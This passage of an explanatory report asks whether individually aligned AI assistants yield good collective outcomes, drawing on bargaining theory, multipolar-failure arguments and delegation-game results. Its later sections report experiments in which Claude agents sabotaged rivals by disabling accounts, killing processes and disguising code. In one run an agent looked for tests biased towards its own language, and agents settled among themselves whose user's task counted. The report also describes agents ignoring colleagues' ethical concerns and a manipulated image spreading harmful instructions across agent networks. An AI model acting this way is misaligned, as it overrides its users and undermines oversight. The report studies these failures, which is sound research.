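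Bargaining has costs, however, which economists call transaction costs. The two people have to find each other, work out what they want, agree on terms and make sure that both keep to them. If this costs 30, it exceeds the gain of 20 and the party goes ahead, even though both people could have been better off. If two AI agents can do the bargaining for 1, the deal leaves a gain of 19.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically in digital markets by making it cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. In slides for a workshop that September, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explained that many transaction costs are labour costs, which advanced AI could lower radically. The slides also include a counterpoint from an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about buying envelopes. An errand is sometimes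 part of what a person enjoys, and doing it for her then doesn't help her.

Lower bargaining costs could also make new kinds of arrangement possible. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents reduce the cost of finding out what people want, enforcing contracts and verifying identities, so markets can use designs that were previously impractical. This matters most when many people are involved. Suppose the party harms 60 neighbours by 1 each, and a deal with all of them would produce a gain of 20 before bargaining costs. If bringing each neighbour into the deal costs 1, bargaining costs 60 and the deal isn't worth making. If it costs 0.1 per neighbour, bargaining costs 6 and leaves a gain of 14.

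But each of the 60 neighbours would still prefer the other 59 to pay, and an assistant that serves only its own user may advise her to wait. Easy communication doesn't remove this social dilemma. The neighbours would need a rule, such as a deal that takes effect only if nearly everyone contributes.

The chapter warns of congestion and price obfuscation, and calls the net effect on welfare an empirical question. Congestion could mean assistants booking every restaurant in town, or landlords sorting through thousands of applications from people who barely want the flat. Sellers could respond to price-comparing agents with obfuscation, moving part of the price into fees that are harder to compare.

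A user also can't easily tell whether her agent is acting in her interest. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a shopper who is happy with her agent's purchase cannot see whether it found the best offer, had an incentive to promote sponsored products or kept her information private. This problem fits the alignment-first view quite well, because it concerns the relationship between one user and one agent. It also suggests that market incentives alone may not fix the problem, since the company that makes the agent may earn more by leaving it unfixed.

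Shahidi and colleagues write about markets, where buyers and sellers have chosen to deal with each other. Extending their argument to noise, pollution or dangerous technology needs further justification, because the people harmed may not know whom to bargain with, and some may have no agent at all. Who starts with which rights also matters more in these cases. A neighbour who values her lost sleep at 60 but has only 20 to spend cannot buy quiet from a host who is entitled to make noise. The host could even announce parties he doesn't want and collect payments for cancelling them, and easier bargaining would help him do this.

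### Help with finding common ground

Some disagreements are about what a group should do together, and payments are a poor way to settle them. The hope is that AI can help people find a position that most of them accept. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024.

Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the winners. Participants then criticised the leading statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. More than 5,000 people took part in the research.

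In 56 per cent of comparisons, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by a person in the mediator's role. Their views also tended to converge during the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results.

Ranking options can break a tie between favourites. Suppose three residents disagree about when parties should end. Ann prefers ten o'clock, then midnight, then no limit. Ben has the opposite order. Cy prefers midnight, then ten o'clock, then no limit. The three options tie if each resident names only a favourite, but midnight beats each of the others by two to one if they compare the options in pairs. An AI that can predict such rankings can test hundreds of proposals without asking people to vote on each.

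The 56 per cent figure is a modest lead, and agreeing with a statement is easier than giving something up. Ben may agree in a discussion to a midnight limit on music and still turn the volume up at one. The study shows that AI can help people discuss a disagreement, but not whether they would keep to what they agreed.

The Habermas Machine also supports the alignment-first view less than it may seem to, because it served the whole group rather than a single user. Somebody had to build it, choose the voting rule and persuade everyone to use it, which makes it closer to an institution than to a personal assistant. If a country came to rely on one such system, anyone who gained control of it would have enormous power.

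Giving every person an assistant to represent her in the discussion would spread that power more widely. Each assistant would have to be cheap enough for everyone and simple enough to use without training, and would have to report its user's opinions correctly even on questions she had not thought about. The assistants would still need a rule for combining the opinions they reported.

### Conditions for the view to hold

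All three arguments assume that people notice a problem in time, can make binding agreements, and know enough about each other to find a deal.

Defenders of the alignment-first view argue that a capable assistant would help its user notice risks, because good forecasts are part of what it provides. In one of Critch's stories, two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate automatically with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Defenders reply that an AI capable enough for this job should be able to estimate the risk and warn its government beforehand, and that few leaders would irreversibly hand over the decision to a system that could not.

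That reply is plausible but depends on leaders judging their systems well. They may trust a system with deterrence because it has done very well at logistics and intelligence, although nobody has tested it at deterrence. Having people make the final decision is not a complete remedy either. In another version of the story they do, but the faulty system misinforms them and the war still happens.

People must also act on the warnings they get. Governments and experts have often given or received good advice that changed nothing. Defenders of this view can point to institutions' reasonable record overall, since they supply clean water, keep most strangers from harming each other and have so far prevented nuclear war. But those institutions had years or decades to adapt, so the argument is much weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

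Binding agreements are easiest where a court can enforce them. Companies can use courts, but competition law may stop them from agreeing to slow down, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is usually collusion. A government would have to permit the agreement or impose the limit itself. No court has comparable power over states. The alignment-first answer is that a few great powers could monitor each other, or jointly build an AI system whose main purpose is to enforce their treaty. Each power would need to verify that the system does only this, so alignment is again the bottleneck.

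Bargaining through agents should help most with what the parties know about each other, since agents can exchange far more information than their users would have time for. But an assistant that serves its user well will not always share what it knows. In the dispute over the party, the host would accept as little as 40 and the neighbour would pay up to 60. If his agent insists on 55 and hers claims that she can't go above 45, the talks may fail even though exchanging messages takes almost no effort. Defenders of the view expect more capable agents to be better at finding the overlap, and the two agents could also give their true figures to a mediator that both trust.

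## The view that many aligned assistants can still fail together

A mediator can find the overlap between two users' limits only if both assistants report those limits truthfully, and an assistant that serves its user well may have a reason not to. Incentives like this lead some people to doubt that alignment is enough. They argue that even if every assistant is capable and faithful to its user, large numbers of users and assistants create additional problems.

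### From one user to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified the ways people delegate to AI systems by whether one or several people, and one or several systems, are involved. One person can delegate to one system, as in an assistance game. One person can delegate to several systems, like a shopkeeper with separate agents for buying, pricing and advertising. Several people can share one system, as the groups that used the Habermas Machine did. Many people can also delegate to many systems. An organisation counts as one person if it is united enough for a system to treat it as a single person.

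Critch and Krueger observed that most safety research dealt with one person and one system, and argued that this arrangement would not last, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once a single party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control. The system's makers may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never discussed this because they didn't expect to succeed. The makers can earn money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own. The predictions about copies and rivals describe today's AI market quite well.

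It is less clear whether people will cope. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a reason for optimism. Governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a reason for pessimism, they cite the First World War, in which generals had not worked out how to fight with or against industrial weapons.

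They also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. The faster half would do 14 years' worth of thinking in about five days, so a treaty that needed the other half's consent could come far too late.

Critch and Krueger don't predict which side is right. They recommend working on problems involving many people and many AI systems before anyone urgently needs the answers. This is a fairly modest conclusion, since preparing for a disaster can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely.

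### A cost that shrinks as the group grows

Some of the problems follow from arithmetic. Suppose an action gives one user a benefit of 1 and causes a total harm of 3, split equally among n people, including her. She bears 3/n of the harm, so her net gain is 1 − 3/n.

| People who share the cost | User's share | User's net gain from acting | Each person's result if everyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
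| 2 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −2 |

The action gives the user 1 and destroys 3, split equally among the n people in the group, so the group loses 2 overall whatever its size. But an assistant aligned with its user considers only her net gain, which is 1 − 3/n. It refrains when n is below 3, is indifferent when n is 3, and acts when n is above 3. If everyone's assistant acts, each person gains 1 from their own assistant's action and loses 3/n from each of the n actions, ending at −2. When n is above 3, acting is best for each user whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

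The assistant that books every restaurant table in town fits this pattern. Suppose a diner gains 1 from keeping all her options open, and the blocked tables cause a total loss of 3, shared equally among the town's diners. If only two people ever eat out, her share of the loss is 1.5, so her assistant books just one table. In a town with 100 diners, she gains 0.97 overall and each of the others loses 0.03, which is hardly enough to complain about. If all 100 assistants do the same, each diner ends up 2 worse off. An agreement to stop would therefore be worth 2 to each of them, but anyone who quietly broke it would still gain 0.97.

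People could always have done this by telephone, but nobody bothers if ringing every restaurant takes 2 units of time and effort. When an assistant reduces that to 0.01, the theoretical problem becomes a real one. Low transaction costs can therefore make new nuisances possible as well as new deals. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that AI could remove technical, legal and social barriers that have held selfish behaviour back.

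The example depends on each neighbour bearing only a small part of the harm. If all of it fell on one neighbour, he would notice and could bargain with the person causing it. The restaurants also have a simple remedy, since charging 1 for booking everywhere would remove the gain in a town of any size. Air pollution and overfishing are harder to prevent because the air and the sea have no owner who can charge for their use.

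### Deals that fail although both sides would gain

Even with only two parties, where neither can act anonymously, a deal can fail because each knows things the other doesn't. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to her. The buyer values it at either 10 or 4, and the seller thinks the two are equally likely. If she asks 10, she sells half the time and earns 5 on average. If she asks 4, she always sells and earns 4. An assistant aligned with the seller therefore asks 10.

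Half the trades then fail, although each would have created value. If all the trades happened, the average gain would be 7, half of 10 plus half of 4. At the seller's price, the average gain is only 5, so 2 is lost. Sending more messages won't recover the loss, because a buyer who values the item at 10 gains by claiming it is worth only 4 to him.

A cleverer assistant for the seller would not fix this either. It might also offer the item at a price of 4, with some chance q that the sale goes through. A buyer with a value of 10 could expect to gain 6q from that offer, so the seller would have to lower the price of a guaranteed sale from 10 to 10 − 6q to stop him from taking it. Her average earnings would then be 5 − q. This is highest when q is zero, so her assistant would give the low-value buyer no chance to buy.

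Different rules would help in this example. If the buyer named the price, he would offer almost nothing, the seller would accept, and every trade would happen. A law that set the price at 4 would also work. These rules change who gets how much, but they produce the full 7.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no set of rules can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens while both sides take part willingly and no outsider pays a subsidy. This holds even for the rules of a trusted mediator. Their theorem, unlike the example, requires private information on both sides. The buyer and the seller each know only their own value, the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.

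The loss is often modest. In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best rules allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. These rules block 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but keep 84 per cent of the possible gain, because the blocked trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

Hammond and colleagues cite the theorem when they argue that general progress in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because these come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. But the theorem also assumes that nobody can prove what an item is worth to them, and AI agents might be able to. Suppose the buyer's agent in the first example could prove a value of 4. A low-value buyer could then get the item for 4, and the seller could infer from a lack of proof that the value was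 10. Every trade would happen, and the seller would collect the whole 7. Hammond and colleagues describe research on agents that reveal private information only when guaranteed that doing so won't leave them worse off.

The same problem is more dangerous when the alternative to a deal is a fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from James Fearon's three explanations for war between rational states. The states may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, they may have private information about their strength, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement.

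Clifton thinks the first explanation is the weakest. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100, country A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 20. Fighting is worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average. If they instead held a lottery with the same odds, perhaps based on a war simulator that both trusted, A could expect 60 and B 40. A lottery is possible even if the territory can't be divided.

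The lottery works because both countries accept the odds. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. A then expects 60 from a war and B expects 50. Together they want 110 from something worth 100, so no settlement satisfies both. If war cost each side 30 instead of 20, they would want only 90 and could settle. Clifton reports a related theorem about countries with private information about their strength. A settlement that both countries would accept whatever their strength exists only if war is costly enough, because it has to satisfy each country even when that country is as strong as it could be.

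### Promises, threats and rival ideas of fairness

Even a fair settlement is of little use if one side can break it later. Hammond and colleagues mention one theory of the First World War, in which Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not commit to not using it. War in 1914 could then look better to Germany than a peace that Russia might rewrite in 1924. Two countries with fast-improving AI could be in a similar position, and giving each an honest and capable adviser would not bind either one to an agreement.

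Better ways to commit would help here, but they would also make threats more effective. In a game from Clifton's agenda, one party can threaten another. Without a threat, both get 0. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

If the threatener can't bind itself to carry out its threat, the target should refuse. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 2 by carrying out the threat without changing the target's decision, so a rational threatener wouldn't do it. If the threatener binds itself first, for example by running software that it cannot stop, the target must choose between losing 5 by giving in and losing 10 by refusing, so it gives in. But if the target first commits never to give in, the threatener can only lose 2 by making a threat, so it makes none.

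Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. Clifton calls this a commitment race. If both commit at the same time, the threatener carries out the threat against a target that cannot give in, so the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Both assistants may have served their users as well as anyone could, given what they knew when they committed.

Human societies restrict such commitments to some extent. Clifton points out that the law doesn't usually let someone arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. Software could let people bind themselves to threats without the law's help. It could also help criminals who need their victims' trust, since people are more likely to pay a ransom for stolen data if they are sure of getting it back.

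Binding commitments are also dangerous if they rest on a mistake, and a threat may be convincing because nobody can intervene. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the system's operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it.

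Clifton describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. The target adopts an additional goal that it doesn't really care about, and makes that goal slightly easier to threaten than the things it does care about. A rational threatener then aims at the surrogate, so carrying out the threat does no real harm. This works only if the threatener believes the target has adopted the goal and the change doesn't make threats much more attractive. Clifton also warns that research on commitment could make threats easier.

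Bargaining can fail even without threats, private information or broken promises, because there are often several reasonable agreements. Suppose A and B can share 10 units, but B has no use for more than 5. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 5. A rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives both the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 10 for A and 5 for B, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33.

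There are respectable arguments for both rules, and an assistant might sincerely consider either fair. If A's assistant has committed to the second rule and B's to the first, they demand 6.67 and 5, which add up to 11.67, so there is no deal. Clifton proposes that agents commit to a more flexible procedure, such as a series of alternating offers, because a single take-it-or-leave-it rule is brittle. But the agents then have to agree on the procedure, which may favour one of them.

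### What AI changes and what is old economics

These problems can all arise without AI. Fishermen, neighbours and generals faced them long ago, and economists worked out much of the theory for people and companies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert on Critch's essay about multipolar failure, explained its central idea by saying that to understand some outcomes, it makes more sense to look at the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, unions and regulators, than at what particular firms do.

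Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person rejoins them, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. He argues that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may do little to stop an industry-wide race, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which the companies compete.

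*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* retells the story of the runaway factories with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces managers before engineers, and another reverses the order. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, which makes the idea vivid but isn't evidence for it, because Critch wrote the endings. He regards better agents and gentler competition as complementary remedies, and he doesn't think every RAAP is harmful. For example, he supports a proposal for a market in which companies compete to supply good regulation.

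The case that AI makes the old problems worse depends mostly on speed, copying, correlated behaviour and the way people select their agents. Speed can leave people too little time to notice a mistake. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 30 per cent more than the other, which always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round raises the price by about 29 per cent, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. A shopkeeper has about seven weeks to notice if the programs update once a day, but less than a minute if they update every second.

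Automated reactions can also contribute to large financial losses. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while competing trading programs bought and sold at great speed. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that the programs had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too far, so society can adapt to fast agents. But it adapted after the crash, and some failures leave no chance to learn from them.

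Because AI agents can be copied, their number no longer depends on the number of people. One company can run as many negotiators as it can afford. Larger networks also let small errors and attacks spread. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text had fallen from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent. The average loss was roughly 6 per cent per rewrite, which an editor might accept in a single article. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current systems, but the way errors build up doesn't depend on a particular model.

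An attack can spread even faster. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they talked to one another. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, for example, it reaches a million in 20 steps. Testing one agent alone would miss most of this danger.

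Many agents behave in correlated ways because a few companies train the models behind them. Suppose one agent's check misses a certain kind of error 5 per cent of the time. Three agents checking independently would all miss it about once in 8,000 cases, but three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it once in 20. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that people can mistake such a failure for genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion.

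Similarity might also help agents cooperate. An assistant that knows the other 99 assistants are copies of itself might reason that they will all make the same choice. If they all book every table, each user ends at −2, and if they all refrain, each ends at 0, so it refrains. Some philosophers endorse this reasoning. Others object that one assistant's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so the assistant should take those choices as given. This reasoning also doesn't protect the group from a user whose assistant is different.

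Selection works more slowly but may matter most. Developers and users keep the agents that perform well and discard the others, so agents can become more aggressive even if nobody wants them to. Hammond and colleagues are particularly concerned about selection by relative performance. Suppose a trading agent can take an action that costs its owner $1 and a rival $3. An owner who looks at her profits will reject the action, but a contest that ranks the two agents will reward it, because the agent comes out $2 ahead. People have selected firms and managers by profit for centuries, but a company can retrain or replace its AI agents in days and copy the winner everywhere.

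Small advantages can also compound. A company that grows 2 per cent a year faster than its competitors doubles its relative size in about 35 years, and this may never look urgent enough for a regulator to act. If automation made the process ten times faster, the same change would take about three and a half years.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which divide fairly well along these lines. Unequal information and problems of commitment and trust are classic problems in economics. Selection pressures, network effects and destabilising feedback also exist without AI, but the speed and copying of AI agents can strengthen them considerably. The remaining two are security risks among interacting agents and emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has but its individual members don't. For example, several models that each pass a safety test could carry out separate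 steps of one cyberattack. Emergent goals have the least evidence, and Hammond and colleagues call current understanding of them rudimentary.

### Whether developers could simply build altruistic agents

An obvious response is to build assistants that care about everyone. The shared-cost example requires only modest altruism, since an assistant that weighs a stranger's loss one third as much as its user's refrains from the harmful action in a group of any size. In the seller example, an assistant that weighs the buyer's gain slightly more than one third as much as the seller's asks for 4 instead of 10, and every trade happens.

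But users may not choose such assistants. Suppose 50 people in a town of 100 have selfish assistants that book every table, and the other 50 have considerate assistants that refrain. Each person loses 1.5 because of the 50 assistants that book. The users of those assistants also gain 1, so they end at −0.5 and the others at −1.5. However many people switch, users of selfish assistants stay 1 ahead of users of considerate ones. Users who compare results will keep switching until everybody is at −2. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues think changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

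This reasoning may be too pessimistic about a market with a few large providers. If a provider serves m of the n people and all its assistants act, each of its users gains 1 and bears a cost of 3m/n from those actions. Once the provider serves more than a third of the people, its users are better off if all its assistants refrain, so it has a reason to build in some restraint. But each user would still prefer that her own assistant act while the others refrain, and a smaller competitor could offer her an assistant that does.

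A law that covers every assistant avoids this difficulty. With 100 people, a user who buys a considerate assistant while everyone else's assistant still acts gives up 0.97. A law that makes all the assistants considerate raises her result from −2 to 0, so she could sensibly refuse to buy one on her own and still vote for the law. Altruism that depends on a law is partly an institutional solution, though, because somebody has to write and enforce the law.

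Developers can still try to make agents more cooperative without a law. In simple simulations, agents cooperated better when researchers gave them an aversion to unequal results or made them care more about future rewards. Hammond and colleagues think developers might also be able to change the training data to remove harmful dispositions, such as vengefulness or a tendency to see every negotiation as a fight over a fixed amount. Users should accept these changes more readily than altruism, because an assistant that abandons good deals out of spite is bad for its user as well.

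Other failures would remain even if every assistant were altruistic. Two assistants that both want a fair division can still commit to different rules and fail to reach a deal. An altruistic assistant may be easier to threaten, because it would respond to a threat against any stranger. To avoid causing harm, it also has to know that its action is harmful, which is difficult when a million people each lose a tiny amount. Pricing programs that react to each other's prices, and copies that share a blind spot, can also fail without selfish goals.

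## Whether good individual assistants add up to a good joint result

People who prioritize alignment and people who doubt that alignment is enough disagree first about whether a bad joint result must mean that some assistant served its user badly. Settling this requires a way to tell how much of a loss comes from faults in the assistants and how much from faults in how they interact.

### Dividing up the loss

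*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models a situation in which each person hands all her choices to her own agent, and the agents then deal with each other. Every outcome has a value for each person and a possibly different value for her agent. The agents act on their own values, but whether the result is good depends on the people's values.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures that run from 0 to 1. The table shows these measures for the two traders from the prisoner's dilemma. Each trader has a competent assistant with exactly his preferences, and both assistants defect.

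| Measure | Meaning | Traders' assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its user's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent gets to the best it could do, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely each agent's preferences match the welfare of the whole group | about 0.05 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best result for the group | 0 |

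The value of 0.05 depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. This report uses the method from the paper's experiments. The value is low because the best outcome for one trader is the worst for the other.

The main theorem sets an upper limit on the users' loss, which is the gap between the best average result they could have had and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

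The first term is the loss caused by misaligned agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of user i's agent, m̂ᵢ is how much the outcomes matter to that user, n is the number of users, and K is a constant that depends on the measure of distance.

The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. w* is the best average result the agents could reach, w₀ is the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average when agents make individual mistakes. CC is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the users', and R is a remainder that is zero when the same conversion fits every pair.

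For the traders, individual alignment is 1, so the first term is 0. The assistants make no individual mistakes, so w_ε equals w₀. Their payoffs are the traders' own, so r is 1 and R is 0. This leaves (1 − CC)(w* − w₀). The best average is 2 and the equilibrium average is 1, so with a collective capability of 0, the loss is at most 1 per trader. The traders lose exactly that much, getting 2 together instead of 4, and none of the loss comes from an assistant misunderstanding or disobeying its user.

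The traders' conflicting interests cause a separate loss. Each would ideally get 3, but no outcome gives 3 to both. Better assistants can't close this gap between the ideal and the best achievable result, which Sourbut and colleagues relate to collective alignment.

Other payoffs make the failure much worse. Suppose each trader gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and leaves the other with 0. Each trader still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, each gets 99 less than if both had cooperated. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full gap between the best and worst possible results, even with perfectly aligned and competent agents.

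Nearly identical interests don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other player gets 2 less. If they name the same number, they simply receive it. Both players mostly want high numbers, but if one names 100, the other does better by naming 99, which gets 101. The same reasoning then leads to 98, and so on down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, so each player receives only 2. Real players may well stop reasoning long before they get there.

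Even if assistants have both kinds of capability and are perfectly aligned with their own users, their joint result may not be fair. Suppose one option gives Ann $100 and Ben nothing, another gives Ann $40 and Ben $10, and without a deal both get nothing. Each assistant rates outcomes from 0 to 1, where 1 is its user's best. The first option scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the second 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so assistants that maximise the total score choose the second, although it produces half as much money. Neither user can then do better without making the other worse off, but how much each user gained depended on how the assistants combined their scores.

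Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the four measures can vary independently. A company can therefore test one assistant thoroughly and still not know how well a group of them will cooperate. In simulations with small random games, the users' average result improved with each measure, though alignment mattered more than capability.

The theorem rules out the strong form of the alignment-first view, which holds that individual alignment is enough by itself, but nothing above refutes the weaker form. Collective capability includes anything that helps agents reach a better joint result, such as promises, communication and institutions. Sourbut and colleagues remark that agents in a true prisoner's dilemma can only defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in one to begin with. Someone who puts alignment first can therefore accept the theorem and expect capable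 assistants to find a contract or some other way out.

### How much the word "aligned" covers

Sourbut and colleagues call an agent fully aligned if its preferences are the same as its user's, so a selfish trader's fully aligned assistant is also selfish. Suppose instead each assistant gives the other trader's payoff 0.6 times the weight of its own trader's. If the other side cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 to the assistant and defecting is worth 3. If the other side defects, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Both assistants therefore cooperate, and each trader gets 2 instead of the 1 they would get with selfish assistants.

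Individual alignment has dropped from 1 to about 0.7, on the same measure of distance as before. Assistants that match their users' preferences less closely have made both users better off. Each user now gets 2 instead of 1 because of the two assistants together, so the increase doesn't show that either assistant on its own serves its user better than a selfish one would. Either trader alone would still gain by switching back to a selfish assistant.

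Developers already want assistants to consider people other than the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people whose interests still matter. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should be courteous to other people's AI agents if they are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat hostile agents with suspicion. It should generally put ethics ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict.

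An assistant that followed this text would avoid some of the failures described in the theory. The two traders had agreed to exchange goods, and an assistant that promises quality goods while planning to send cheaper ones is being dishonest. If both assistants refuse to deceive, each trader gets a payoff of 2.

Honesty helps less when nobody has promised anything. The seller who asks 10 from a buyer who may value the item at only 4 isn't lying, and her honest assistant would presumably ask 10 too. When an action harms many strangers slightly, the result depends on how much weight an assistant gives to their interests. An assistant could be called considerate whether it gave them a tenth as much weight as the user's or half as much.

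OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based a grading scheme on it in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, choosing six criteria: absolute prohibitions, lawful conduct, non-discrimination, privacy, creators' rights and autonomy. Several of these can protect people other than the user. Shen and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trains its models on the document.

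The answer therefore depends on which kind of "aligned" assistant developers have actually built, and finding that out requires experiments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At the start, no agent knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 of these episodes with each model, watching each episode for four hours.

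Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and fought back. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's.

The researchers sorted the endings into force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce and no settlement. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent first locked the others out, then relented. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

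A truce is better than sabotage but may not give the users what they wanted. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had set. The contest may have been a sensible way to settle the conflict, since at most one of the three tasks could have succeeded anyway, but the agents decided among themselves which user's wishes would count.

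People who put alignment first can rightly object that these agents were not aligned, since someone who wants a program translated does not usually want her colleagues' accounts disabled. The agents also fell well short of the standards in Anthropic's own text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what aligned agents would do. It is better evidence that testing an agent alone misses something, because sabotage can only show up when the agent has rivals.

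Anthropic's researchers also saw failures among agents that weren't hostile. They asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. This looks like the problem with the assistants that book every table, where the whole group shares the harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. Anthropic gives few details of these two tests, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often such failures happen.

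### Teams that share a goal

Agents that work for the same client have no reason to work against each other, and they might catch each other's mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal, for instance to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In two other tasks, the agents wrote software, in one to recommend news articles and in the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

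With Opus 4.1, an older Claude model, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, "ethics" meant agreement with principles the researchers took from Claude's constitution. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer sepsis cases.

Another language model graded the proposals and might have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Single agents also refused more tasks, and refusals scored well on ethics, but 78 per cent of the gap remained when the researchers compared only proposals that answered the request.

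The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. They ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The difference in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to under 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to under 0.01 for sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 for news. The two OpenAI models tested showed no general gap. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

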